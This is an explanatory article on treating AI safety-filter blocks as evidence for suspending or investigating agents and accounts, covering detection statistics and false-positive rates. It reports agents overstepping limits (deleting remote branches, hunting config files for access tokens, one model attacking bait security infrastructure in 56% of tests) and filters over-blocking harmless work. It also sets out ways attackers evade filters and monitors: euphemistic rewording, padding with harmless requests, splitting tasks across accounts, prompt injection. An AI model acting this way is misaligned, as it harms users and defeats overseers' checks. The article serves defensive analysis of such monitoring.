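# Safety filter blocks as a signal for suspending or investigating AI agents and accounts

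## What safety filters block, how blocks are counted and what a count can trigger

Companies that offer AI models to the public seldom rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. They also run safety filters, which are classifiers, separate from the main model, that check inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can stop them. Each stop is called a block. When one account collects many blocks, the provider has to decide whether the number means anything. It could ignore the number, since the filter has already stopped what it flagged, or it could warn the customer, slow the account down, ask an employee to investigate, or close the account.

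One reason to act on repeated blocks is that filters miss some harmful requests. Someone who is blocked thirty-nine times may succeed on the fortieth attempt, and the earlier blocks are a warning of that. But filters also block harmless requests, and a virologist or security tester can be blocked every week without meaning any harm. Which consideration matters more depends on how often filters err, how rare misuse is, and how much a wrong suspension harms the customer.

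An AI agent is a model that acts as well as answers. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. It runs under an account, which is the customer record. People who talk of suspending an agent may mean either the running program or the account, so "agent" here means only the program.

### From prompt to action

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant why a laboratory experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. In the older system at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an input filter checked the prompt and an output filter checked the answer as the model produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output filter worked without the prompt, so an attacker could tell the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" and the answer would look innocent by itself. The replacement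 is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then each batch of the answer together with the prompt. It may therefore let the virus question through at first and then block the reply halfway.

Many filters work in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and flags suspicious ones, which a more accurate classifier that uses more compute then examines. Only the second stage can block an exchange. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, whose threshold they had set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chat conversations. At those rates, 1,000 ordinary requests would produce about 100 first-stage flags and about one block, so a provider that counts "safety flags" needs to know which stage they came from.

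OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes further checkpoints in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. For higher-risk uses, one classifier monitors the model's internal activations as it generates text. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the stream to the user while a separate check decides whether the text resumes or stops for good. All conversations also pass through a fast classifier that detects biology, chemistry and cybersecurity topics and sends those exchanges to a second model, which sorts the response by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. This second model would probably block a response to the virus question, because OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as a kind of help it restricts, though it can relax the restriction for vetted users. An honest virologist who has not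 applied for vetted access would therefore be blocked even though the filter had applied its policy correctly.

An agent may take hundreds of actions in response to a single request, and each may need its own check. Providers run these checks at different points. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that evaluates a coding agent's action before it runs. If the classifier blocks the action, it never happens, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reviews the model's written reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, so a pause may come after the damage.

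### Six blocks in a thousand requests

If a filter checks 1,000 requests from an account in a month and blocks 6, the block count is 6 and the block rate, which is the count divided by everything the filter checked, is 0.6%. Microsoft shows customers of its Azure cloud the total blocked requests and the block rate over time, and its *Azure OpenAI monitoring data reference* lists "Blocked Volume" and "Total Volume Sent for Safety Check" as separate metrics. The total sent for safety check is the denominator of the block rate, and it excludes anything that skipped the filter. In Claude Code, for instance, file reads and edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier, so the block rate per checked action will be higher than the rate per action overall.

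Count and rate are all that the log contains. To learn whether the blocks were right, somebody has to read the requests. Suppose an expert reads all 1,000 and finds 2 that were harmful, one of which the filter caught. Four more terms now have values:

- The base rate, the share of requests that were harmful before the filter flagged anything, is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%.
- Recall, the share of harmful requests that the filter flagged, is 1 in 2, or 50%.
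- Precision, the share of flagged requests that were harmful, is 1 in 6, or about 17%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flagged, is 5 in 998, or about 0.5%.

The other five blocks are false alarms, meaning blocks on something harmless, and the virologist's block would count as one too. The filter blocked only one in two hundred harmless requests that day, but most of its blocks were false alarms because the account sent so few harmful requests.

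Whether six blocks is a lot depends on the filter. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for its check on coding-agent actions, so 1,000 harmless actions would produce about 4 false blocks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's newer chat filter refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or half a block per 1,000. Six blocks per 1,000 actions or queries would be close to normal for an average innocent account under the first filter, but twelve times the expected number under the second.

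The count also depends on whether the provider adds up blocks by session, end user, account, organisation, group of similar requests or model version. Suppose the account belongs to a company whose customers use its chat assistant. The invented figures below all describe the same month.

| Unit of counting | Requests checked | Blocks | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session of one customer | 8 | 4 | 50% |
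| That customer, all sessions | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| The account | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| The organisation, with ten accounts | 40,000 | 14 | 0.035% |
| Near-identical requests from 60 accounts across the service | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Everyone using the same model version | 5,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.05% |

The blocks don't stand out in the organisation's totals, but one end user accounts for five of the account's six, and suspending the whole account would also affect everyone else who uses it. Block rates can mislead when the unit is small. A session of two requests with one false alarm, for example, has a block rate of 50%. Microsoft's report on potentially abusive users lists both a count and a ratio for each person, which guards against reading too much into either.

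In the row for similar requests, each of the sixty accounts sent about five requests and met one or two blocks, a pattern that no single account's figures would show. It could be distributed misuse, in which a harmful task is split over many requests, sessions or accounts so that each part looks ordinary, or it could be a class of students with the same homework. A stateless monitor judges each item alone, so it can detect neither. A stateful monitor also uses what it received earlier, but it needs some way to link related items. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) explicitly assumes, for its user-level defence, that the provider can link an attacker's activity across sessions through a stable identifier, such as an account.

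Often the provider has no such identifier. In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends but does not require that companies building products on its models attach a code for each of their users. Without that code, the provider sees a single customer and cannot tell which of its users is causing trouble. For some requests to Astra that carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor cannot link the steps of a task and therefore cannot pause it automatically.

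Changing a filter can change the number of blocks even when users behave as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. A security tester who was blocked once a month could be blocked much more often after upgrading. A threshold carried over from the old model would then flag people because they had switched models.

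### What lies behind a block

Account sanctions are designed for blocks caused by users who intend harm. Such a user may keep rephrasing a refused request until a version passes, and each blocked attempt adds to the count.

An agent can also trigger a filter because an attacker has taken control of it. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. It would then be right to stop the agent but wrong to suspend the account, because the user is the victim.

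Agents can also overstep or err with no attacker involved. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", listed the branches of a code repository on the remote server and moved to delete them, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic distinguishes such overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as an agent wrongly believing that a shared resource belongs to a test. It also lists the possibility of a model with its own goals, which it had not seen in practice when it wrote the post.

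How often agents overstep varies with the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security infrastructure within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A customer who gave both models the same honest task could therefore get many blocks with one and none with the other.

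The remaining blocks are false alarms. OpenAI warns in the same post that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no direct link to cybersecurity. Some blocks involve no judgement. Anthropic explains in its documentation that Claude Code denies an action, to be safe, when the server that reviews its actions returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

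A search through configuration files for access tokens looks the same whether a thief ordered it, malicious text on a web page prompted it or the agent tried it as a shortcut. Six blocks may also come from an agent trying the same command six times. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the contents of files and pages the agent has read so that hostile text cannot sway the verdict. The classifier therefore lacks evidence that would distinguish some of these causes. This matters little for blocking, since a dangerous action should be stopped whatever caused it, but a sanction against an account is fair only if the account holder is the cause.

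### What a provider can do with the number

The possible responses range from a notice to a permanent ban. A provider may tie any of them to a block limit, which is the number of blocks after which it stops an agent's session or hands it to a person. Claude Code, for example, sets its limits at three blocks in a row or twenty in total. For each response, the table lists the consequences of a mistake and the question the provider would need evidence to answer.

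| Response | Cost if the blocks were false alarms | What evidence would justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Annoyance | Do the blocks exceed what this filter produces for harmless users? |
| Delay of an answer during a second check | Seconds | Is this one answer doubtful? |
| Rate limit, a cap on requests per hour or day | Slower work until the cap lifts | Would many quick attempts help somebody get past the filter? |
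| Pause of one agent session | Lost time, or a failed overnight job | Is the agent on a dangerous course, whoever set it? |
| Human review | Staff time and the user's privacy | Could a reader learn what the count leaves open? |
| Temporary suspension | Everyone behind the account loses access for a while | Do the blocks trace back to the account holder? |
| Permanent ban | Lasting loss of access, unless an appeal succeeds | Is there proof of intent or of grave harm? |

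A mild response can still be hard to reverse. Human review doesn't limit the user's access, but once an employee has read a private conversation, nobody can undo that. A pause is milder in the ChatGPT app, where the user may be able to check the agent's actions and resume, than through OpenAI's programming interface, where the task stops. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's product without affecting the others, but its documentation warns that it cannot currently lift such a block.

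A provider can also tighten the filter for one account, a step between a warning and a suspension. OpenAI lists extra monitoring and a more restrictive blocking configuration among its options, and it calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. A stricter filter blocks more, so the account's count will rise even if its user does nothing new, and the provider should not treat that rise as confirmation of its suspicion.

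Human review is the usual way to find out what caused a block count. Authorised Microsoft employees may examine flagged content and suspicious patterns of use, then confirm or correct the classification. Microsoft also advises customers who monitor their own users to combine block counts with other signals before throttling or suspending anyone.

Some of those other signals can come from the filter itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a filter that returns a safe or unsafe verdict, a policy category and a confidence score. An application can then block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse immediately and send a low-confidence case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Six high-confidence blocks for malware and six low-confidence blocks for medical questions give the same count, but only the malware blocks give much reason for suspension.

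The EU's Digital Services Act lists factors to weigh before suspending someone for misuse, though legislators wrote the list for online platforms that host users' content, not for AI services. Article 23, in the text that Prighter publishes, requires platforms to consider at least four factors: the absolute number of offending items in a given period, their proportion of everything the person submitted, the gravity of the misuse, and the person's intention where the platform can identify it. A block count corresponds to the first and a block rate to the second. Categories and confidence scores help in judging gravity. To judge intention, the provider has to look at what the user asked for and what the agent had read before the filter stopped it.

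## The arithmetic of setting a threshold on blocks

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who intend harm. It adopts a rule that flags 90% of the hostile accounts and only 0.1% of the rest. The rule will flag 90 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, a precision of about 8%. If the provider suspended every flagged account, about eleven in twelve suspensions would be mistaken.

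The base-rate fallacy here is to overlook how rare hostile accounts are. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a system. He relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, but he had no experiments from computer security.

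The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct by AI agents, uses this formula to restate each monitor's precision at a realistic base rate. The adjustment can be very large. The rule above would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the accounts were hostile. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the problem by reporting, instead of precision, how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. That works for comparing monitors, but a rule for accounts with a 10% false-positive rate would flag 100,000 innocent customers in the example.

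The formula also shows that cutting false positives would improve precision far more than raising recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lift it to 47%. One way to cut false positives is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes policies of waiting before responding. For accounts, the provider must then decide how many blocks to wait for, and over how many requests.

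### Heavy users, light users

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical filter that blocks 0.4% of an innocent user's requests and 5% of a hostile user's. The 5% figure is low because hostile users also send ordinary requests and some of their harmful ones get through.

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, say 20 blocks a month, but this mostly measures how much people use the service. An innocent customer who sends 10,000 requests a month can expect 40 blocks and will exceed the limit nearly every month, while a hostile user who sends 200 can expect ten and will almost always stay under it.

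Dividing blocks by the number of requests corrects for volume, but the resulting rate is too unstable to separate innocent users from hostile ones when they send few requests. Suppose the rule flags any account with a block rate of 5% or more. A single block is then enough to flag a user who sends 20 requests. At that volume, about 7.7% of innocent users will have at least one block, and about 36% of hostile users will have none.

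A better limit narrows as the number of requests grows. A common choice is the expected rate plus three standard deviations, which for an expected rate p and n requests is p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n). *The impact of the introduction of liquid based cytology* used limits of this kind to compare 45 English general practices by the share of their cervical samples that were inadequate. With the practices in order of sample numbers, the limits form a funnel, wide for small practices and narrow for large ones. The same formula gives these limits for accounts:

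| Requests | Expected blocks, innocent user | Upper limit | Expected blocks, hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 59 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 460 | 5,000 |

The limit easily separates the two kinds of user at 1,000 requests or more, but it fails at 20, where a single block exceeds it. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when the expected number of blocks is below one.

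It also assumes that all innocent accounts share the same underlying rate. A hospital and a recipe website have different rates, and at high volumes the limit is so tight that ordinary differences between customers will push some accounts over it. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* corrects for it in audit data from 41 hospitals. The uncorrected funnel marked several hospitals as outliers. After the correction, one remained as worse than expected and one as better.

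In network security, a proportion has clearly worked better than a count for detecting port scanning, in which attackers try one network address after another, often to find vulnerable servers. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, studied a day of connections to each of two research laboratories. The share of connections that failed separated known attackers from everyone else, but the number of failures did not. At the larger laboratory, about 99.5% of known attackers had reached only inactive addresses, partly because a firewall blocked the services they wanted. The other visitors split sharply into those who nearly always failed and those who nearly never did. Safety filters do not divide users this cleanly if hostile users get 95% of their requests through.

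### Wald's sequential test

A monthly limit also makes the provider wait until the month ends. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method for testing the evidence after every observation and stopping as soon as there is enough to decide.

For each request, the test asks how much more likely the outcome would be from a hostile user than from an innocent one. A block is 5% ÷ 0.4% = 12.5 times as likely. A clean request is 95% ÷ 99.6%, or about 0.954 times as likely, so it counts slightly in the user's favour. If requests are independent, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score, to which each block adds ln(12.5), about 2.53, and from which each clean request subtracts about 0.047:

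score = 2.53 × blocks − 0.047 × clean requests

Some 53 clean requests therefore cancel one block.

The alarm threshold depends on the error rates the provider will accept. Suppose it wants to flag at most 0.01% of innocent accounts and miss at most 10% of hostile ones. If the alarm is triggered when the likelihood ratio reaches some number A, every history that triggers it is at least A times as likely from a hostile user as from an innocent one. The total chance of an alarm is therefore also at least A times as high for hostile users. For that chance to be 90% for hostile users and 0.01% for innocent ones, A can be at most 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Wald's approximation sets the threshold at this maximum, which is ln(9,000), or about 9.1, on the logarithmic scale.

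Three blocks in a row give a score of 7.6, which is too low to trigger the alarm, and a fourth raises it to 10.1, which is enough. An account with blocks on its 3rd, 9th, 15th and 22nd requests would also trigger the alarm, with a final score of about 9.25. An average innocent user gets four blocks scattered over 1,000 requests, which would give a score of about −37. A fixed limit of four blocks would treat the last two accounts identically.

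Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it classifies the user as innocent. With the same error targets, this threshold is about −2.3, and a new account would reach it after 49 clean requests.

Under the assumed rates, the test should flag about 100 innocent accounts and 90 hostile ones, for a precision of 47%. A provider with enough staff to examine about 200 accounts could review them all. But the flag would be a poor basis for automatic suspension, since about half the suspended accounts would be innocent.

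Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates reaches a decision in fewer observations on average. Even so, by Wald's approximation the test needs about 98 requests on average to reach a verdict on a hostile user, and about 93 of those will have passed the filter. Port scans are much easier to detect. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connections succeed and 20% of a scanner's do, so each failure adds ln(4), about 1.39, to the score and each success subtracts the same amount. With a 1% false-alarm target and 99% detection, four straight failures are enough to flag a scanner. Their program caught all 122 scanners that the larger laboratory's existing system had flagged. It needed 4.0 attempts on average, while the existing system waited for 20 addresses. When they raised the scanner's assumed success rate from 20% to 40%, the expected number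 of attempts rose from 5.4 to 11.8. Detection is even slower with a filter that seldom blocks hostile users, because most of their requests pass just as ordinary users' requests do.

The method can also run inside a single agent's session. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test at every step to predict whether the agent's final output will be correct, while controlling the rate of false alarms. The test uses a series of quality scores, which carry more information than a yes-or-no block.

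### When the assumptions fail

The calculation treats requests as independent, but in practice one block makes another more likely, because people rephrase blocked questions and agents retry blocked commands. If requests were independent, the chance that three more blocks would immediately follow an innocent user's first would be about 1 in 16 million. If each retry instead has a 50% chance of being blocked, the chance is 1 in 8. An impatient customer could then trigger the alarm less than a minute after the first block.

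Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only the first connection to each address. A provider could similarly count several attempts at the same request as one event. But then a hostile user who rephrases a request until it passes would also generate only one event, even though that persistence is among the best evidence a provider has.

When false flags cluster in the same sessions, a rule that stops a session at its first flag stops fewer harmless sessions than it would if flags were independent, but a rule that waits for several flags stops more. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, set one AI agent to press another for a secret and used a small classifier on the second agent's internal activations to flag moments when that agent seemed about to give in. The threshold flagged 5% of harmless calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never gave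 in had a median of 23 calls, so if flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes should have had at least one flag. Only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same episodes.

Raghav therefore recommends setting the threshold for stopping an agent per episode. But a threshold strict enough to halt only about one harmless episode in twenty caught just 26% of leaking episodes, while the looser per-call threshold had caught 82% of leaking calls. The data used to set the threshold also mattered. When Raghav set it on the episodes used to train the classifier, it halted 29% of harmless new episodes, about six times the target.

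A test can control false alarms without assuming independence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a guarantee for a related test, and the guarantee requires only a ceiling on the chance of a bad event at every step, whatever happened before. Retries break even that condition, because an innocent user who has just been blocked has a chance far above 0.4% of being blocked again. The provider could raise the assumed block rate for innocent users to cover retries, but each block would then be weaker evidence and detection would take longer.

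Innocent users whose block rates are truly high are a more lasting problem. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to security testers and virologists whose work triggers blocks on 5% of their requests. The test will flag about 900 of them, since their records look like those of hostile users. Precision falls from 47% back to about 8%. Collecting more requests from these accounts would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion. The provider needs a different kind of information, such as proof of the customer's profession.

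Filter updates shift everyone's score at once. With the weights above, an innocent user's score drifts downwards as long as the filter blocks fewer than about 1.8% of their requests. If an update pushed the rate above that, the score would drift upwards, and a provider that kept the test running would eventually flag every active innocent account. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter system for AI agents that records the policy version with each decision. A provider with this record can weight blocks from each version separately.

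A hostile user can also offset blocks with harmless requests. Since 53 clean requests cancel one block, sending 53 harmless questions after each block keeps the score from rising, and this is easy to script. The provider could look for smaller excesses over the block rate of innocent users. A test tuned to a block rate of 1.8% would eventually catch such a user, but by the same approximation it would need about 600 requests on average.

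Dividing the work among accounts is even simpler. Four blocks on one account cross the threshold, but one block on each of four accounts leaves every score at 2.53 or less. The provider could add the scores if it knew the accounts belonged to one person, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provider cannot always tell from request records alone which accounts' answers are being combined.

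Wald's test stops when it reaches a verdict, but accounts remain in use afterwards. If the provider stopped checking an account after 49 clean requests, an attacker could send 49 recipe questions and then begin an attack. If the provider instead let the score keep falling, someone who stole an account with a score of −37 could collect 18 blocks in a row without triggering an alarm. Restarting the test every month avoids both problems but gives each innocent account twelve chances a year to trigger a false alarm. At 0.01% per test, about 1,200 innocent accounts would trigger one each year. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) addresses the same accumulation of false alarms by running its detector on 50 streams in which nothing had changed, recording the detector's highest value on each, and setting the alarm at the 97th percentile of those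 values.

### Control charts for a whole model version

Besides monitoring individual accounts, a provider needs to notice when the block rate changes across everyone using a model version, because such a change can make all the account thresholds wrong. The usual tool is a control chart, which plots a rate over time against limits that mark its normal variation.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 requests a day for one model version, and that over the first eight days it blocks 500 a day on average. Three standard deviations on either side give limits of 433 and 567. These figures are invented:

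| Day | Blocks | Outside 433–567? | Outside 318–682? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | No | No |
| 2 | 530 | No | No |
| 3 | 590 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 510 | No | No |
| 5 | 420 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 470 | No | No |
| 7 | 540 | No | No |
| 8 | 460 | No | No |
| 9 | 910 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 935 | Yes | Yes |

The narrower limits raise alarms on days 3 and 5, when nothing unusual seems to have happened. They assume that requests are independent and have a constant chance of being blocked, so they allow only for random variation, which is tiny at a million requests a day. Real traffic also changes with weekends, school terms and the news. *The I′-chart* notes that this standard assumption often fails at high counts and recommends adjusted limits there.

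The limits of 318 and 682 come from a correction by the statistician David Laney, which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains. The correction measures how much the rate typically changes from one day to the next and widens the limits accordingly. In the example, the average change over the first eight days is about 69 blocks, which makes the limits 2.7 times as wide. Days 3 and 5 now fall inside the limits, and the jump on day 9 is still outside them. Even well-chosen limits will produce some false alarms. If normal variation crosses them on 0.27% of days, as it would under a bell curve, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 63%.

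A jump like the one on day 9 has several possible causes:

- A filter update can raise the rate for all customers from the hour of its release. To check, the provider can run the same saved requests through the old and new versions.
- A new customer can add many blocks through one account while everyone else's rate stays the same. A company that moderates violent posts would do this without any misuse.
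- An attack may appear as many similar requests, often from recently opened accounts, with frequent rewording after blocks.
- Changed model behaviour can raise blocks on answers or actions while blocks on users' prompts stay level. An update that makes an agent more willing to search for passwords would have this effect.

Breaking down the total number of blocks helps to distinguish a changed threshold from a change in the traffic or the model. Microsoft's dashboard separates blocks by category and shows the severity of everything its filters flagged, including content they let through. If blocks double while the distribution of severity stays the same, someone has probably lowered the blocking threshold. If severe content has increased, the traffic or the model has more likely changed.

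Hospitals have faced a similar problem in deciding when a rise in deaths calls for an inquiry. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites statisticians who tested sequential methods on past deaths at a children's heart unit in Bristol and among patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. The paper proposes using such methods to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI system that judges medical software. If the running total of disagreements crosses a threshold, it recommends reviewing the software, the judging system, its criteria and the mix of cases together. It also warns that switching off a system that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard, so the replacement needs checking first. The same caution applies on day 9, when staff might want to turn off a new filter because it blocks too much.

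### Misuse that never becomes a block

All these methods rely on blocks, which record only what the filter caught. A hostile user who has found wording the filter doesn't recognise might have a block rate of 0.1%, below the innocent average. Wald's test would count nearly every successful harmful request as evidence of innocence, and the user's score would fall faster than an honest customer's.

In the opening example, the rule leaves 998,910 accounts unflagged, and 10 of them are hostile. An unflagged account is therefore almost certainly innocent, but that was already true before anyone looked at the blocks, because only 1 account in 10,000 was hostile. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The 10 hostile accounts left unflagged may also include the most capable attackers, because they got past the filter.

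The selection problem affects the 90% figure as well. To calculate recall, a provider needs to know how many hostile accounts exist, and it usually discovers them through blocks or other alarms. If 200 more had escaped every alarm, the rule's true recall would be 90 out of 300, or 30%, and the provider could not detect the mistake from the block log. Jung and colleagues had this problem with their port-scan data. The laboratories' software recognised certain worms only when they found a web server and tried to infect it, so worms that found none looked like ordinary visitors. To sort the unlabelled visitors, the researchers used the share of failed connections, which their detector also measured, and they admitted that the argument was "nearly circular".

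A block doesn't show whether the request was harmful, since nobody sees what the user would have done with the answer. *Persona Guardrail* therefore treats block rates as a way to find cases worth investigating and says they do not measure false positives or false negatives. To measure both, reviewers would also need to read a sample of the requests the filter let through.

Random sampling is laborious when misuse is rare. If 1 in 10,000 unblocked requests is harmful, reviewers must read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they read 3,000 and find none, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A provider can save effort by sampling more heavily from requests that the filter came close to blocking, but this again favors requests that the filter scored as suspicious.

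## How often filters block harmless requests, and whose

The 0.4% block rate used so far for innocent users is an assumption. Published measurements range from zero to 100%, and they depend at least as much on which requests the testers chose as on the filter.

### Measurements on real traffic

The lowest rates are those Anthropic reports for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had prioritized resistance to attacks over everything else. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic describes this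 increase as not statistically significant.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor's 0.05% flag rate by running the filter on live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without blocking anything. The false alarm rate can be no higher, since the 0.05% includes any flags on harmful queries. Comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% overstates the improvement, because a version of the older design flagged only 0.073% in the same paper. Two intermediate designs flagged even less than the successor, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

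Filters that cover more topics block more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass a flagged request to a weaker model. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it counts as a block here because the filter stops Fable 5 from answering. Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, which is not comparable with a rate per request. If every session had 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

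*PGuard* (2026) presents an Alibaba filter that reads the protected model's internal activations and covers 29 categories of risk. The filter flagged about 4–5% of harmless text queries from real traffic, roughly ten times the rate assumed in the earlier calculations.

### Measurements on benchmarks

Benchmark prompts are labeled, so testers can measure a filter's false-positive rate directly, but each benchmark defines "harmless" differently. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, on everyday instructions and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) also used OR-Bench, to test an 8-billion-parameter filter. Hu (2026),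 in *Safety-Flag*, combined about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, kept their original labels, and used general-purpose models as filters.

| Filter | Harmless requests in the test | Share flagged or refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 805 everyday instructions | 1.4% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard | 1,000 OR-Bench prompts | 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard | 417 prompts on the same topics as harmful ones | 6% | Xin and colleagues |
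| OpenAI's moderation service | The same 417 | 5% | Xin and colleagues |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | The same 417 | 14% | Xin and colleagues |
| Prompt Guard, a Meta filter for manipulated prompts | The same 417 | 100% | Xin and colleagues |
| 8-billion-parameter filter | 100 prompts matched to harmful ones | 26% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
| 8-billion-parameter filter | 400 OR-Bench prompts | 35% | *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* |
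| Six general-purpose models | About 700 items labelled harmless | 10% to 85% | Hu |

The two OR-Bench results, 2.2% and 35%, differ partly because *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counted every harmless prompt that went unanswered, including those the main model refused by itself. On its 100 matched prompts, the model refused 8% with no filter, and adding the filter raised the unanswered share by 18 percentage points, to 26%. The studies also used different filters and samples.

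A low false-positive rate can mean that a filter flags very little. JBShield, another filter, blocked none of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, which *HE-Guardrail* attributes to its permissive rules. In tests by Xin and colleagues, InjecGuard and Llama Guard both had a 6% false-positive rate, but InjecGuard caught only about half of the harmful prompts, compared with 96% for Llama Guard. The same filter can also block too much in one test and too little in another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too much, but Hu found that ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, because its policy covers only four types of harm and the benchmarks covered many more.

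### Why the two kinds of rate differ

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons filter that raised refusals by 0.38 points on ordinary conversations. Its false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and 26% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

Few people send graduate-level chemistry questions, so blocks on them barely affect the average block rate. If these questions made up 1 in 1,000 requests, and the filter blocked 26% of them and nothing else, the overall block rate would be 0.026%. A chemist who sent only such questions would still be blocked about one time in four. A benchmark of difficult cases therefore overstates the block rate for most customers, but it may come close to the rate for a specialist.

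Developers also choose these rates when they set thresholds. Before measuring anything, Sharma and colleagues decided that their filters could add up to 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, and up to 5 points on the borderline requests in OR-Bench.

Fable 5 had the same problem on a harder set of GPQA questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model’s accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, apparently because of its safeguards. The drop suggests that the filters stopped a large share of the questions, but it is not itself a block rate, because the weaker model that takes over may still answer blocked questions correctly.

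### The requests and the people who send them

In the study by Xin and colleagues, most false positives concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual or adult content. Filters flagged requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, a short history of cruelty to animals, and a description of how the Columbine school shooters planned their attack. The researchers attribute the errors to words such as "bomb" and "commit suicide", which trigger filters even in historical or medical discussions. The ranking of categories partly reflects the prompts the researchers chose, so it could be different for blocks in real use.

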